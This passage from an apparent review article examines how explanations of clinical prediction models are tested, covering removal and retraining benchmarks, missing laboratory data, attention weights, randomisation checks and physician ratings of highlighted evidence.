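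The model classified only 57% of the test scans correctly and found 53% of the malignant lesions. Its AUROC averaged 0.73 over the three classes and was 0.81 for malignant lesions. Poolpol and colleagues argue that an explanation should be faithful to whatever a model has learned, however accurate the model is. That is right as a definition, but a model that had learned a clear sign of cancer might rely on a small area of the scan, whereas this one relies on diffuse texture, and a different explanation method might then rank first. Poolpol and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking may not carry over to stronger models.

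### Tests that nobody ordered

Attention masking suits images because a missing patch of a scan has no meaning of its own, but a missing lactate result in a health record usually means nobody thought the patient needed the test, which researchers call informative missingness.

The presence of a laboratory test order can be a strong signal, even without the result. *Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) studied 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of 272 laboratory tests, having an order for the test was associated with whether patients were alive three years later. For 118 of 174 tests, the timing of the order predicted survival better than the result did.

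In *Preserving Informative Presence* (2025), Sim, Hahn and colleagues found a similar pattern on general wards in South Korea. They were studying a commercial warning score, and several of them work for its developer. More than 80% of patients who stayed stable had no lactate result, compared with 7% of those who later deteriorated. An experimental model that used only age and vital signs had an AUROC of 0.831. Adding whether staff had ordered laboratory tests, but not the results, raised this to 0.849.

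Testing after surgery also reflects doctors' suspicion. In *Prediction of postoperative infections by strategic data imputation and explainable machine learning*, patients who developed infections had about six times the odds of being tested on the seventh day for C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, as patients who did not. *Discovery of data quality issues in electronic health records*, a review of critical care data, reports that more than 40% of automatically selected predictors were indicators of missing values.

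A removal test can fail to separate the effect of a lab result from the effect of the decision to order the lab test. Suppose a man in intensive care has a normal lactate of 1.1, and the screen highlights it.

| Version of the record | Estimated risk of death |
|---|---|
| Complete | 0.30 |
| Result replaced with an average, test still marked as done | 0.31 |
| Test deleted | 0.18 |

The model relies on the fact that lactate was ordered and ignores the result. Someone who ran only one of the tests would miss this, concluding from the deletion that the result matters a great deal or from the replacement that the entry is irrelevant. Both tests should therefore be run and reported separately, and ideally the explanation should highlight "lactate ordered" instead of "lactate 1.1".

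Filling a gap with a realistic number can also mislead. The warning score usually treats a missing result as normal. When Sim and colleagues instead filled the gaps with values close to the average for tested patients, the mean score of stable patients rose from 7.7 to 10.6 out of 100, and the AUROC fell from 0.918 to 0.883. This is probably because staff mostly test patients who worry them, so the average tested patient is sicker than the average patient. A removal test that uses such averages could raise a healthy patient's estimate by making her resemble the patients who get tested.

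Developers can withhold some of this information from a model. In *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues (2026) describe a transformer that uses 39 laboratory tests to predict 162 complications in patients with myeloma or ovarian cancer. They filled in every missing result and marked it as present, so the transformer had no information about which tests staff had ordered on a given day. It still received the number of days with measurements and the time between them. A model that used only such counts and time spans had an average AUROC of 0.649, compared with 0.734 for the full model.

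### Entries that stand in for each other

Suppose a discharge note mentions heart failure and the drug list includes furosemide. A model starts from a risk of 0.10 and adds 0.40 if it finds one or both of these entries.

| Version of the record | Estimated risk | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.50 | |
| Without the note | 0.50 | 0 |
| Without the drug order | 0.50 | 0 |
| Without both | 0.10 | 0.40 |

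Suppose a patient's record contains a note and a drug order, and either one is enough to keep the model's estimate unchanged. Removing them one at a time has no effect, so neither appears to matter, although removing both would lower the estimate by four fifths. Removing the top three features can fail in the same way. If the explanation ranks the note first and the drug order tenth, the drug order remains in the record, and comprehensiveness (the drop in the estimate after removal) is zero.

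The note alone produces the full estimate of 0.50, so its sufficiency score is zero, a perfect score. When an entry is enough for a prediction but removing it changes nothing, the record probably contains a substitute, unless random entries alone also produce 0.50.

To find substitutes, testers have to remove entries in groups. Trying every combination soon becomes impractical, since a record with 200 entries has 19,900 pairs and about 1.3 million sets of three. It is easier to use medical knowledge to remove everything that records the same condition: the diagnosis code, the note, the drug and the scan.

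Lübberstedt and colleagues could remove features in pairs because they had only 39 laboratory tests and age to consider. Their records contain two estimates of how well the kidneys filter blood, both calculated from creatinine and age. Removing one lowered the AUROC for kidney disease by 0.043, removing the other lowered it by 0.039, and removing both lowered it by 0.086. The two separate losses add up to 0.082, so each estimate compensated only slightly for the loss of the other. But creatinine itself was still in the record, and the model may have used it instead. These removals also switched off the marker for the presence of a result. That setting probably never occurred in training, so some of the loss may be an out-of-distribution effect.

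Removing age from the trained model harmed its predictions of cardiovascular disease more than removing any other feature. Yet when the researchers trained the model again without age, the median AUROC over all diagnoses changed by only 0.004. They suggest that the new model recovered age from the kidney estimates, whose formulas include it. On data from an American myeloma registry that lacks those estimates, leaving out age lowered the median AUROC by 0.024. The comparison is loose because the first result is for cardiovascular disease and the others are medians over many diagnoses. It still illustrates how a trained model can rely on a feature that a newly trained one could do without.

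### Later layers that compensate

Later parts of a model can also compensate for a change in earlier parts, so the output changes less than it otherwise would. This is called self-repair.

The softmax is one reason removal tests can give the wrong answer. In the earlier RETAIN example, deleting one code shifted attention weight to another, which partly made up for the deletion.

Layer normalisation, a standard step in transformers, can also make a removal test give the wrong answer. It rescales each position's numbers to a fixed average and spread. If a position holds (4, 2, 0) and removing an entry halves this to (2, 1, 0), normalisation turns both into about (1.22, 0, −1.22), so the next layer receives the same input as before the removal.

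Whether this makes the test wrong depends on the question. The small change after self-repair is the right answer for a doctor who wants to know whether the estimate would have been different without the furosemide order, but it understates the order's role for an engineer who wants to know whether the original prediction relied mainly on it. Running the test once with the attention weights fixed and once with them recalculated answers the two questions separately, although fixing the weights puts the network in a state it would never reach by itself.

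Self-repair can also affect explanation methods. Fan and colleagues suspect it explains why DeepLIFT did worse than random highlighting three times, each time on a model with attention. GIM adjusts its gradients for both the softmax and layer normalisation, so it should have had an advantage in those models, but it ranked first in only one combination, which had no attention layer. Fan and colleagues think its benefits may appear only in much larger transformers. The benchmark therefore gives no direct evidence that correcting for self-repair improves explanations of hospital models.

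### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues proposed to solve the out-of-distribution problem by training a new model on the altered data. Their procedure, remove and retrain (ROAR), has four steps:

1. Calculate the explanation for every example in the training and test sets.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10% of features in each example with a fixed value.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered training set and measure its accuracy on the altered test set.
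4. Repeat with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the features.

A faster fall in accuracy indicates a better explanation. The new model can learn that the replacement value carries no information, because that value is present throughout its training. Hooker and colleagues trained five models for each setting to allow for chance differences between training runs.

Integrated Gradients and plain gradients both did worse than random removal in this test, although they had seemed to work when the model wasn't retrained. Two methods that combine gradients from many noisy copies of an image did far better than random removal.

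ROAR no longer tests the original model, which is its weakness. Suppose a hospital's model uses the heart failure note and ignores the furosemide order, and the explanation correctly highlights the note. ROAR removes the note from every record and trains a new model, which learns to use the order instead. Accuracy hardly changes, so the correct explanation gets a bad score. *GANMEX* (2020) makes this objection in general terms and describes ROAR as more of an indicator of how well a method finds the key features of a dataset.

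Hooker and colleagues accept that the retrained model differs from the original, and that accuracy may not fall until every copy of some information is removed. But they argue that if accuracy does fall, the removed features were very likely informative to the original model. This is plausible when both models have the same design and the data contain few substitutes for the removed features, but medical records contain many. A hospital auditing a model it has bought needs evidence about that model, whereas ROAR is better suited to finding out which measurements carry information about an outcome.

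### ROAR on intensive care records

Meng, Trinh and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability and fairness evaluation of deep learning models on MIMIC-IV dataset*, applied ROAR to predictions of death in hospital. They used the first 24 hours of 43,005 intensive care stays, with 164 features for each hour. In steps of 10%, they replaced the highest-ranked values in both the training and test sets with the feature's average and retrained the models.

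One of the five models, a recurrent network called IMV-LSTM, has attention weights that can be used directly as an explanation. It was also the most accurate, with an AUROC of 0.955. The table shows the area under its performance curve as more features are removed, so a lower area means a better explanation. The precision–recall measure focuses on the minority of patients who died.

| How features were ranked | Area, precision–recall | Area, AUROC |
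|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.669 | 0.915 |
| Plain gradients | 0.566 | 0.884 |
| Attention | 0.533 | 0.892 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.465 | 0.863 |
| Feature ablation | 0.408 | 0.830 |
| ArchDetect | 0.382 | 0.805 |

ArchDetect, which performed best in all five models, scores each value by its effect when added to a record of zeros. Attention did better than random removal but clearly worse than Integrated Gradients, and slightly worse than plain gradients on AUROC.

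How the researchers filled gaps in the data affects these scores. They copied each patient's results forwards and backwards in time, so a single lactate test could fill all 24 hours. Removing a random half of the values would leave about 12 copies, which helps explain why random removal did so little damage. A method that ranks all the copies highly has an advantage over one that picks out only the hour of the blood test.

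Meng and colleagues also found that ArchDetect picked similar features in different models. For any two models, at least two thirds of the features that appeared on either top-50 list appeared on both. They treat this as support for the method because "the ground truth set of important features is unique". That may be true of a dataset, but two models can reach similar accuracy using different features, and faithful explanations of them should then differ. Agreement between models therefore supports the method only if the aim is to learn about the data.

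### Clues in the shape of the gap

Retraining creates another problem, because the new model can learn from the pattern of what is missing. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, trained a classifier only on the masks showing which pixels an explanation had selected. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a classifier that saw the full pictures.

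Something similar could happen with patients. Suppose an explanation highlights lactate in people who die and blood pressure in people who survive. Once the highlighted values are removed, a record without a lactate belongs to someone who died. The retrained model can therefore stay accurate without using any measurements, and the explanation appears to have failed.

Rong and colleagues developed a test called ROAD (remove and debias), which makes the gaps harder to detect by filling each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. With a fixed replacement value, removing the most important pixels first and removing the least important first gave unrelated rankings of eight explanation methods (a rank correlation of −0.01). With the new filling, the correlation was 0.61. Rankings with and without retraining also agreed closely, at 0.84 and 0.94 for the two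 orders of removal, so they dropped the retraining and cut the computing time by about 99%. Without retraining, the test also evaluates the original model rather than a new one.

Even this version can give a better score to an explanation that contains no more information about the model. Song, Cha and Seo (2023) blurred explanation maps before running the tests in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*. Blurring cannot add information about the model, yet a standard blur improved the average score in 76 of 81 comparisons with ROAR and 78 of 81 with ROAD. Removing pixels according to a blurred map takes out connected areas, which destroys more of a picture than removing scattered pixels does. On photographs of birds, a retrained model was 71% accurate after a random half of the pixels was removed, but 28% accurate after one random rectangle of the same size was removed.

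Song and colleagues tested only images and warn that the bias may take another form in other types of data. Hourly measurements seem vulnerable to it, since six consecutive hours of blood pressure are harder to reconstruct than six scattered hours. A random baseline for such data should therefore remove blocks of the same length as those removed using the explanation.

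## What can comparing models show?

In many papers on medical models, researchers defend the highlights with comparisons instead of a removal test. They train a version of the model without attention, look at what a simpler model relies on, train the same model several times, or apply a second explanation method. These comparisons are easy to run and often informative, but none of them directly tests whether a model used the entries it highlighted.

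### Accuracy with and without attention

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable clinical prediction via attention-based neural network*, predicted which heart failure patients would return to hospital within a year. They had 736 patients from a Beijing hospital, with 105 features each. Their model calculates a weight for every feature, multiplies the feature's value by it, and passes the products to an ordinary neural network:

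α = softmax(Wx + b)

g = α ⊙ x

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC (± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| With attention | 0.667 | 0.691 ± 0.047 |
| Without attention | 0.651 | 0.683 ± 0.041 |
| Logistic regression | 0.655 | 0.684 ± 0.039 |

In Chen and colleagues' comparison, the AUROC was only 0.008 higher with attention than without it, while the scores varied by about 0.04 between the ten repetitions. This is weak evidence for their conclusion that attention improves prediction. The reported p-values, which are below 0.01, come from a test that compared the labels the models predicted, not whether those labels were right. Two equally accurate models could differ on this test if one predicted readmission more often. Attention was also not the only difference between the networks, because the one without it had four hidden layers and the one with it had one.

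A larger gain would be better evidence that the attention layer improves predictions, but it still wouldn't be evidence that the highlights explain them. In the clinical-notes study by Jain and colleagues, attention raised the AUROC by at least 0.08, yet weights taken from another model did about as well. A layer could help without explaining much. In Chen and colleagues' design, for example, each weight depends on all 105 features, so low sodium could count for more in a patient who takes a diuretic. This might improve the predictions, but the display would show one number for sodium without showing its link with the diuretic.

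Attention does not always make a model more accurate. In *Predicting Clinical Events Based on Raw Text*, a model that averaged word vectors predicted deaths and readmissions from full discharge summaries about as well as a pretrained transformer, though the transformer did better on shorter portions of the summaries.

### Agreement with a simpler model

Chen and colleagues also compared the features that mattered most in the attention model and in logistic regression. For the attention model, they counted the patients for whom a feature had one of the ten largest weights. For the regression, they ranked features by the size of their coefficients.

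| Rank | Attention model (patients) | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | NT-proBNP (736) | NT-proBNP |
| 2 | Calcium channel blocker (374) | Systolic blood pressure |
| 3 | Left atrial diameter (225) | Lactate dehydrogenase |
| 4 | Spironolactone (180) | Monocyte ratio |
| 5 | Systolic blood pressure (167) | Height |
| 6 | Sodium (146) | Diastolic blood pressure |
| 7 | Septal thickness (146) | Body mass index |
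| 8 | Left ventricular volume (140) | Phosphorus |
| 9 | Anaemia (135) | Basophil ratio |
| 10 | Platelet count (126) | Platelet count |

The lists share NT-proBNP (a blood marker of strain on the heart), systolic blood pressure and platelet count. Two lists of ten features drawn at random from 105 would share one feature on average, and three or more about 5% of the time. So the overlap is only a little better than chance, although both lists start with NT-proBNP, which is striking.

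This agreement with the regression may reflect facts about heart failure more than facts about attention. NT-proBNP is such a well-established marker of the disease that almost any model trained on these records would probably use it. An "explanation" that ignored the model and named NT-proBNP for every patient would agree with the regression too. A useful control would be to shuffle the NT-proBNP values among the patients, retrain the attention model, and check that the weight on NT-proBNP falls.

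The differences lower in the rankings are also hard to interpret because the rankings measure different things. A coefficient depends on the units of its feature, so recording height in metres instead of centimetres multiplies the coefficient by 100 unless the developers rescale the features first. An attention weight, as in CAML, is only part of the calculation, and later layers can enlarge or shrink each product. In *Limitations of Deep Learning Attention Mechanisms in Clinical Research*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2020) warn of this distortion and recommend designs with no further weights between attention and the output.

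Both lists may also be right. The attention model's list has three ultrasound measurements of the heart and the regression's has none, and the two models may really differ in this way.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) provides good evidence that similarly accurate hospital models can rely on different information. The researchers trained 15 recurrent networks to predict acute kidney injury within 48 hours, using the records of 703,782 patients from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They trained three kinds of network from five random starting points each. On ordinary test data, the networks' precision–recall scores ranged only from 34.6 to 36.6. When the researchers shifted the time of day of each patient's data and deleted blood tests not directly relevant to kidney injury, the scores fell and varied more between networks.

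Two of the networks differed only in their random starting point, yet one was far more sensitive to these changes than the other. The changes also flipped mostly different decisions in the two networks. A highlight on the hour of a blood test could therefore be accurate for one network and misleading for the other. A network trained without timestamps performed just as well on ordinary data, so using the hour wasn't necessary.

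### Training the same model again

Highlights that change after retraining may accurately describe different models, or they may be noise. Either way, the highlights from one training run are a poor basis for a general claim about a disease.

Kim and colleagues tested this on 33,065 people from a Korean national health survey. Their models used more than 120 variables to identify people with diagnosed or treated diabetes. They compared four designs, which had either one or 20 attention layers and either ordinary weights or weights drawn from a learned normal distribution. They trained each design ten times, each time leaving out a different tenth of the people, and correlated the resulting attention weights.

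| Design | AUROC | Average correlation between runs | Concentration of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attention | 0.977 | | |
| One layer | 0.948 | 0.01 | 0.236 |
| 20 layers | 0.968 | 0.10 | 0.048 |
| One layer, weights from a distribution | 0.965 | 0.99 | 0.010 |
| 20 layers, weights from a distribution | 0.976 | 0.66 | 0.010 |

With ordinary weights, the variables that mattered in one run were almost unrelated to those that mattered in the next, although any two runs used data from mostly the same people. The network without attention had the highest AUROC, by a small margin.

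The last column shows the sum of the squared weights. It would be 1 if a single variable had all the weight and about 0.008 if all the variables had equal weight. The sums for the two more stable designs are close to 0.008, so these designs hardly distinguished between most variables. Kim and colleagues attribute this to a penalty in training that pulls the averages of the distributions towards zero.

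The stable designs were not convincing either. Both gave the most weight to how much a person walks and ranked flu vaccination among their top six variables. Kim and colleagues had deliberately included fasting blood glucose, which doctors use to diagnose diabetes, but none of the four designs ranked it in the top six. It came second in a conventional analysis that measured how strongly each variable differed between people with and without diabetes. That analysis and the attention models had no top-six variable in common.

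The way the researchers prepared the data may explain some of this. They coded missing answers as 99,999 and scaled all other values to between 0 and 1. With an attention weight of 0.01, a missing answer would add about 1,000 to the weighted sum, while a recorded one would add at most 0.01. The models may therefore have used attention largely to keep missing answers out of the sum, which would favour variables that are seldom missing. The conventional list is also an imperfect standard, because it includes two survey weights that have nothing to do with health and considers one variable at a time, while the models combine them. Replacing the glucose values and measuring the change in the predictions would show whether the models made little use of glucose or used it in a way that the attention weights did not reflect.

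Other explanation methods are also unstable. In *Signal or noise*, Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) trained convolutional networks to classify electrocardiograms (ECGs), ten for each of nine diagnoses, and applied 12 of these methods to them. All the networks were accurate, with average AUROCs above 0.95. But for most methods, the heat maps that different networks produced for the same ECG had an average correlation of only 0.41 to 0.65. The lowest average was 0.29, for Guided GradCAM, and the highest was 0.82, for SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients for many noisy copies of the input.

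*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose a record contains two nearly identical estimates of kidney function, and each training run produces a model that relies mainly on one or the other. A faithful ranking has to change from run to run. A ranking that always puts the same estimate first will be wrong about some of the models, and one that ranks the two estimates equally is incomplete.

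In one of the paper's experiments, the order of 23% of the feature pairs varied substantially across 50 models trained on the same data with different random seeds. On artificial data, averaging the scores over about 25 models made them nearly constant. However, the average describes what models of this kind tend to rely on, which may differ from what the single model used in a hospital relies on.

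Retraining can also change a patient's predicted risk, and even the treatment recommendation, while overall accuracy stays about the same (*Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, 2026). The paper proposes measuring how widely each patient's estimates vary across retrainings and how often the recommendation changes. If a woman's predicted risk is 42% after one run and 25% after another, her highlights ought to differ too. Stability tests should therefore report how closely the predictions agreed.

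### When explanation methods disagree

Researchers can compare two explanation methods on a single model without retraining it. The methods often give different results. In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of participants said they had encountered such disagreements in their daily work.

Explanation methods disagree partly because they measure different things. In *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction*, published in August 2026, the highest rank correlation between SHAP, LIME and permutation importance was 0.11. Permutation importance shuffles one feature among all patients and measures the loss of accuracy. A rare mutation could have a large SHAP value in the few people who carry it but almost no permutation importance, and both results would be correct.

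Disagreement is harder to excuse when two methods are supposed to explain the same individual prediction. In a July 2026 study of liver disease, *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification*, SHAP and LIME shared between one and four of their top five features. The average overlap was 4.0 for a random forest and only 2.5 for logistic regression, which is a little surprising because logistic regression is the simpler model. Its coefficients could have helped show which method was right.

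Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models*, tested explanations against an outside standard. One of their two Australian datasets came from a hospital whose software raises an alert when a vital sign becomes dangerous and records which vital sign triggered it. The researchers trained models to predict an alert within eight hours, then checked whether the top feature in each explanation matched the vital sign that later triggered the alert. They explained XGBoost, a tree-based model, with SHAP, and a neural network with both SHAP and deep Taylor decomposition (DTD), which divides a prediction among the inputs layer by layer.

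| Explanation | Matched the trigger | Top feature was administrative |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, SHAP | 48% | 37% |
| Neural network, SHAP | 69% | 13% |
| Neural network, DTD | 73% | 2.7% |

An administrative feature, such as length of stay, can never match a vital sign. When the researchers left those cases out, the match rate rose to between 75% and 80% for all three models. For XGBoost, leaving out cases that could not match accounts for the whole rise, because 48 of the remaining 63 is 76%.

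The trigger also records what happened to the patient, which may differ from what the model used. If XGBoost predicted a fall in blood pressure mainly from a long hospital stay, "length of stay" would be a faithful explanation but would count as a mismatch. The match is a good measure of whether the highlight warns a nurse about the right problem, which is closer to usefulness than to faithfulness.

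Brankovic and colleagues found that the methods named the same top feature for 84% of patients, the same top two for 20% and the same top three for less than 3%. For readmission in their second dataset, agreement on the top feature was 55%. The 84% is hard to reconcile with the table. If, for the same patients, XGBoost's explanation starts with an administrative feature in 37% of cases and DTD's in 2.7%, the two can agree on the top feature in at most about 66% of cases. Perhaps the figures come from different groups of patients. A later version of the paper, *Benchmarking the most popular XAI used for explaining clinical predictive models* (2024), concludes that such explanations are "not trustworthy to guide clinical interventions", though they may help to find faults in a model.

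SHAP and LIME both work by feeding altered records to the same model, so if the alterations produce impossible patients, both methods can be wrong in the same way. Some authors still treat agreement between them as proof. *Heart failure risk prediction based on machine learning and interpretability analysis*, from May 2026, reports that SHAP and LIME gave the same top three features and calls these "indisputably the core predictors".

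A June 2026 study, *Early Sepsis Detection Using Heterogeneous Structured ICU Data with Explainable Deep Learning*, is more careful and compares attention with SHAP directly. The two methods agreed most on heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen saturation and lactate. Attention sometimes favoured vital signs that staff measure often, while SHAP gave more importance to laboratory values. The paper counts agreement as support for the model's interpretability but does not count disagreement as a failure, so the comparison is weak evidence that the model is interpretable.

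*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way for developers to adjust, during training, how much explanation methods disagree about a model. Training for agreement may make models easier to explain, but the resulting agreement is not independent evidence that the explanations are right.

### Randomising the model

Two methods might also agree because both mostly reflect the input. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised a control for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They explained a trained network's prediction for an image, then replaced the network's learned parameters with random numbers one layer at a time, explaining the prediction again after each step. The fully randomised network has lost everything it learned, so its explanation should look very different from the original.

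They also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised them. If a heat map of a CT scan stays the same when the network has learned from randomly assigned diagnoses, it cannot explain how the network connects scans with diagnoses.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed these tests. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during backpropagation, failed because its maps hardly changed as the parameters were randomized. The maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which finds outlines without any training. The result for Integrated Gradients depended on the measure. The outline of a bird remained visible in its map after much of the network had been randomized, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar, but the signs of the scores soon became unrelated to the originals.

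Integrated Gradients multiplies each feature's average gradient by the difference between the feature's value and a baseline, so a feature that equals the baseline always scores zero. This matters for medical records, which are mostly empty. Suppose a patient has 40 of 2,000 possible codes and the baseline is an empty record. A trained model and a random one can give nonzero scores only to those 40 codes, so the two explanations will look alike across the whole record. RETAIN's contribution scores are also zero for absent codes. A randomisation test on health records should therefore compare scores only among the entries the patient has.

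*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the test result depends on the images as well as the method. If a picture contains a single object, even a random network's map may outline it. When the researchers built pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label, Guided Backpropagation passed the test.

The choice of similarity measure can also reverse the result. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tested a transformer for medical images that produces its own explanation map. After full randomisation, the new map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original, which suggests a clear failure, but only 10.9% of the highest-scoring tenth of patches were the same, about as many as expected by chance. Cosine similarity is high for any two smooth maps without negative values. For example, the scores (1.0, 1.1, 0.9) and (1.1, 0.9, 1.0) have a similarity of 0.99 although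 they rank the three patches differently. Attention weights are never negative either, so researchers should also compare their rankings.

Arends and colleagues randomised the weights of a network that detects atrial fibrillation. For most of the 12 explanation methods, the new maps bore no resemblance to the originals, but those from SmoothGrad, plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation kept some. SmoothGrad was also the most stable method across training runs and did best in the removal test. Replacing the 30% of the ECG that it ranked highest reduced the AUROC to about 0.50, compared with 0.75 for most methods and 0.92 for GradCAM. SmoothGrad's stability may come partly from the shape of the heartbeat, which is the same whichever network is being explained.

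Attention weights should pass a randomisation test fairly easily, because the model calculates them from its learned parameters. Passing is only a minimum requirement, since even a meaningless score would pass if it changed whenever the parameters did.

### Starting with a readable model

These difficulties are a reason to use a model that needs no separate explanation. In logistic regression, a feature's contribution to the logit is its coefficient times its value. Deleting the feature (setting it to zero) changes the logit by exactly that amount because the other coefficients stay the same. This doesn't hold for RETAIN because its attention weights shift when the record changes.

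The argument is strongest if the readable model is about as accurate as the attention-based one. *Attention-based neural networks for clinical prediction modelling on electronic health records* (Fridgeirsson, Sontag and Rijnbeek, 2023) compared several models on a Dutch database of 2.5 million general practice patients. They included LASSO, a logistic regression that sets many coefficients to zero, and SARD, a transformer that first learns to imitate LASSO and then continues training on the real outcomes. The table shows the models' AUROCs.

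| Model | Death within 30 days | Readmission within 30 days | Dementia within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| LASSO | 0.920 | 0.670 | 0.875 |
| XGBoost | 0.938 | 0.675 | 0.872 |
| RETAIN | 0.936 | 0.665 | 0.856 |
| Transformer | 0.941 | 0.671 | 0.870 |
| SARD | 0.945 | 0.681 | 0.874 |

The best attention model beat LASSO by 0.025 on death and 0.011 on readmission, and did not beat it on dementia. RETAIN, designed to be both accurate and interpretable, did worse than LASSO on two of the three tasks. But the models did not use laboratory results, which Fridgeirsson and colleagues believe could improve the neural networks considerably. The data for all three tasks also came from one database.

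Defenders of more complex models can reply that a small gain in AUROC may matter to patients. Only 1% of the visits in the first task were followed by a death, so even a good model raises many false alarms. SARD scored 0.411 and LASSO 0.338 on the precision–recall measure, which is more sensitive to false alarms. SARD also had the higher net benefit on death and readmission. Net benefit weighs the patients a model correctly identifies against its false alarms.

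The simple model may also be hard to read. Each task had about 2,000 features, and a doctor cannot take in hundreds of coefficients at once. In the dementia model, vitamins B and D had positive coefficients, as if they raised the risk. Fridgeirsson and colleagues suggest that doctors may prescribe them to patients with early symptoms. These coefficients describe the model exactly, but they could mislead someone who took them as medical advice.

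A shorter list of features would be easier to read, but how much accuracy is lost depends on the task. When the researchers kept only the 200 or 20 features with the largest LASSO coefficients, accuracy barely changed for dementia and fell most for death. A hospital could therefore use a short regression to predict dementia with almost no loss of accuracy. To predict death, it would have to accept lower accuracy, or keep the complex model and train a simpler one to reproduce its predictions, as Wood-Doughty and colleagues did with CAML.

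## What can clinicians judge about highlighted features?

A clinician can say whether a highlighted feature is medically relevant, but not whether the model used it. Suppose a cardiologist reviews two models that give the same patient the same risk and highlight the same three entries, but only the first model used them. She sees identical screens and can judge only how plausible the highlights are, so she has no reason to rate the two models differently.

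Plausibility is still worth measuring. A clinician can judge whether a finding supports a prediction, whether the highlights omit an obvious warning sign, and whether an odd entry reflects ward routine more than the patient's condition. But *DARE* (2023), a paper on explanations of biomedical text, warns that a plausible explanation might lead a professional to disregard important words by making them look irrelevant.

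### One physician and 100 codes

Mullenbach and colleagues asked a physician to review the snippets that CAML's attention picks out to support billing codes. They randomly sampled 100 predicted codes from the test set. For each one, the physician saw the code, its description and four snippets from the patient's discharge summary, each chosen by a different method. Without seeing the methods' names, he selected every snippet that he thought adequately explained the code, and could mark the best ones as "highly informative".

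Three of the methods used a trained model: CAML, logistic regression, and a convolutional network without attention. The fourth just picked the four words in the summary that best matched the code's official description, giving more weight to rare words.

The paper gives only the counts. The 95% intervals in the table are calculated from them with Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions.

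| Method | Informative, out of 100 | 95% interval | Highly informative | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching | 48 | 38–58 | 20 | 13–29 |
| CAML | 46 | 37–56 | 22 | 15–31 |
| Logistic regression | 41 | 32–51 | 18 | 12–27 |
| Convolutional network | 36 | 27–46 | 13 | 8–21 |

The physician accepted fewer than half of CAML's snippets, and word matching did about as well, although Mullenbach and colleagues conclude that attention identifies meaningful explanations for each code. Word matching does not use CAML's computations, so it can explain CAML's predictions only by chance. Its score shows how plausible an explanation can seem without any connection to the model.

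The comparison favoured word matching by leaving out the cases in which it found no matching word, about 12% of the total. If those had counted as failures, its score would have been about 42. Word matching also made some poor choices. For systolic heart failure, it picked a passage saying that the systolic pressure in the lung artery was normal. CAML did no better, picking a passage about a leaking heart valve. Logistic regression picked a mention of poor pumping function, which the physician rated highly informative.

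We cannot tell from the overlapping intervals which method was best, because the physician judged all four on the same codes. A paired test would need the number of codes on which his verdicts differed, which the paper does not report. CAML finished ten codes ahead of the convolutional network. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time if he favored CAML on 15 codes and the network on 5, but about 15% of the time if the split was 25 to 15. CAML's five-code lead over logistic regression would not be significant at the usual 5% level under any split.

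The largest uncertainty is that another physician might have chosen differently, and none of these calculations accounts for it. The physician also saw the four snippets side by side, so an acceptable one may have looked poor next to a better one.

### A classifier in place of the physician

Wood-Doughty and colleagues used the same physician's ratings to evaluate their linear imitation of DR-CAML, a version of CAML that also learns from the code descriptions. The imitation has a separate linear model for each of the 8,922 codes, which uses the words in the summary to reproduce DR-CAML's probability for that code. The imitation's outputs had a Kendall's tau of 0.61 with DR-CAML's, so it ranked cases in much the same way, though not necessarily for the same reasons.

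| Source of the snippet | Scored informative, out of 99 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Linear imitation of DR-CAML | 65 | 39–59 |
| DR-CAML | 48 | 34–52 |
| CAML | 44 | 33–52 |
| Word matching | 38 | 33–52 |
| Logistic regression | 35 | 31–50 |

The researchers trained a classifier on the physician's earlier ratings and used it to predict how he would have rated these snippets, which no doctor read. On snippets left out of its training, the classifier was right 67.2% of the time. When the researchers left out all four snippets for a code together, its accuracy fell to 60.6%. The physician had accepted about 42% of the original snippets, so a classifier that rejected everything would have been right about 58% of the time.

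The classifier could not reliably rank the methods either. In the stricter of the two checks, it gave its highest score to the convolutional network, which the physician had rated lowest.

The intervals show the same weakness. The researchers calculated them by drawing random verdicts from the classifier's probabilities instead of applying a cut-off. Nearly all these probabilities lay between 24% and 61%, so the classifier was seldom confident about a snippet. The score of 65 falls outside its own interval because the cut-off turned many near-even guesses into approvals. The imitation scored significantly better than DR-CAML in a paired test on the cut-off scores, but that test treated the classifier's verdicts as if they were the physician's.

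Wood-Doughty and colleagues had first tried to reproduce the original results. Mullenbach and colleagues gave them the ratings, but the file no longer recorded which method had produced which snippet, so Wood-Doughty and colleagues retrained the methods and matched the snippets as well as they could. CAML scored 54 instead of the original 46, and the convolutional network scored 46 instead of 36. They also had to drop one of the 100 cases because they could not identify its discharge summary.

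They conclude that the imitation's explanations are at least as plausible as DR-CAML's. That seems fair, but it depends on one physician's preferences, learned from fewer than 400 snippets.

### Evidence that experts mark in advance

Researchers have to repeat a review like CAML's for every new method. If experts mark the evidence before anyone runs a model, researchers can score any number of methods against the same marks.

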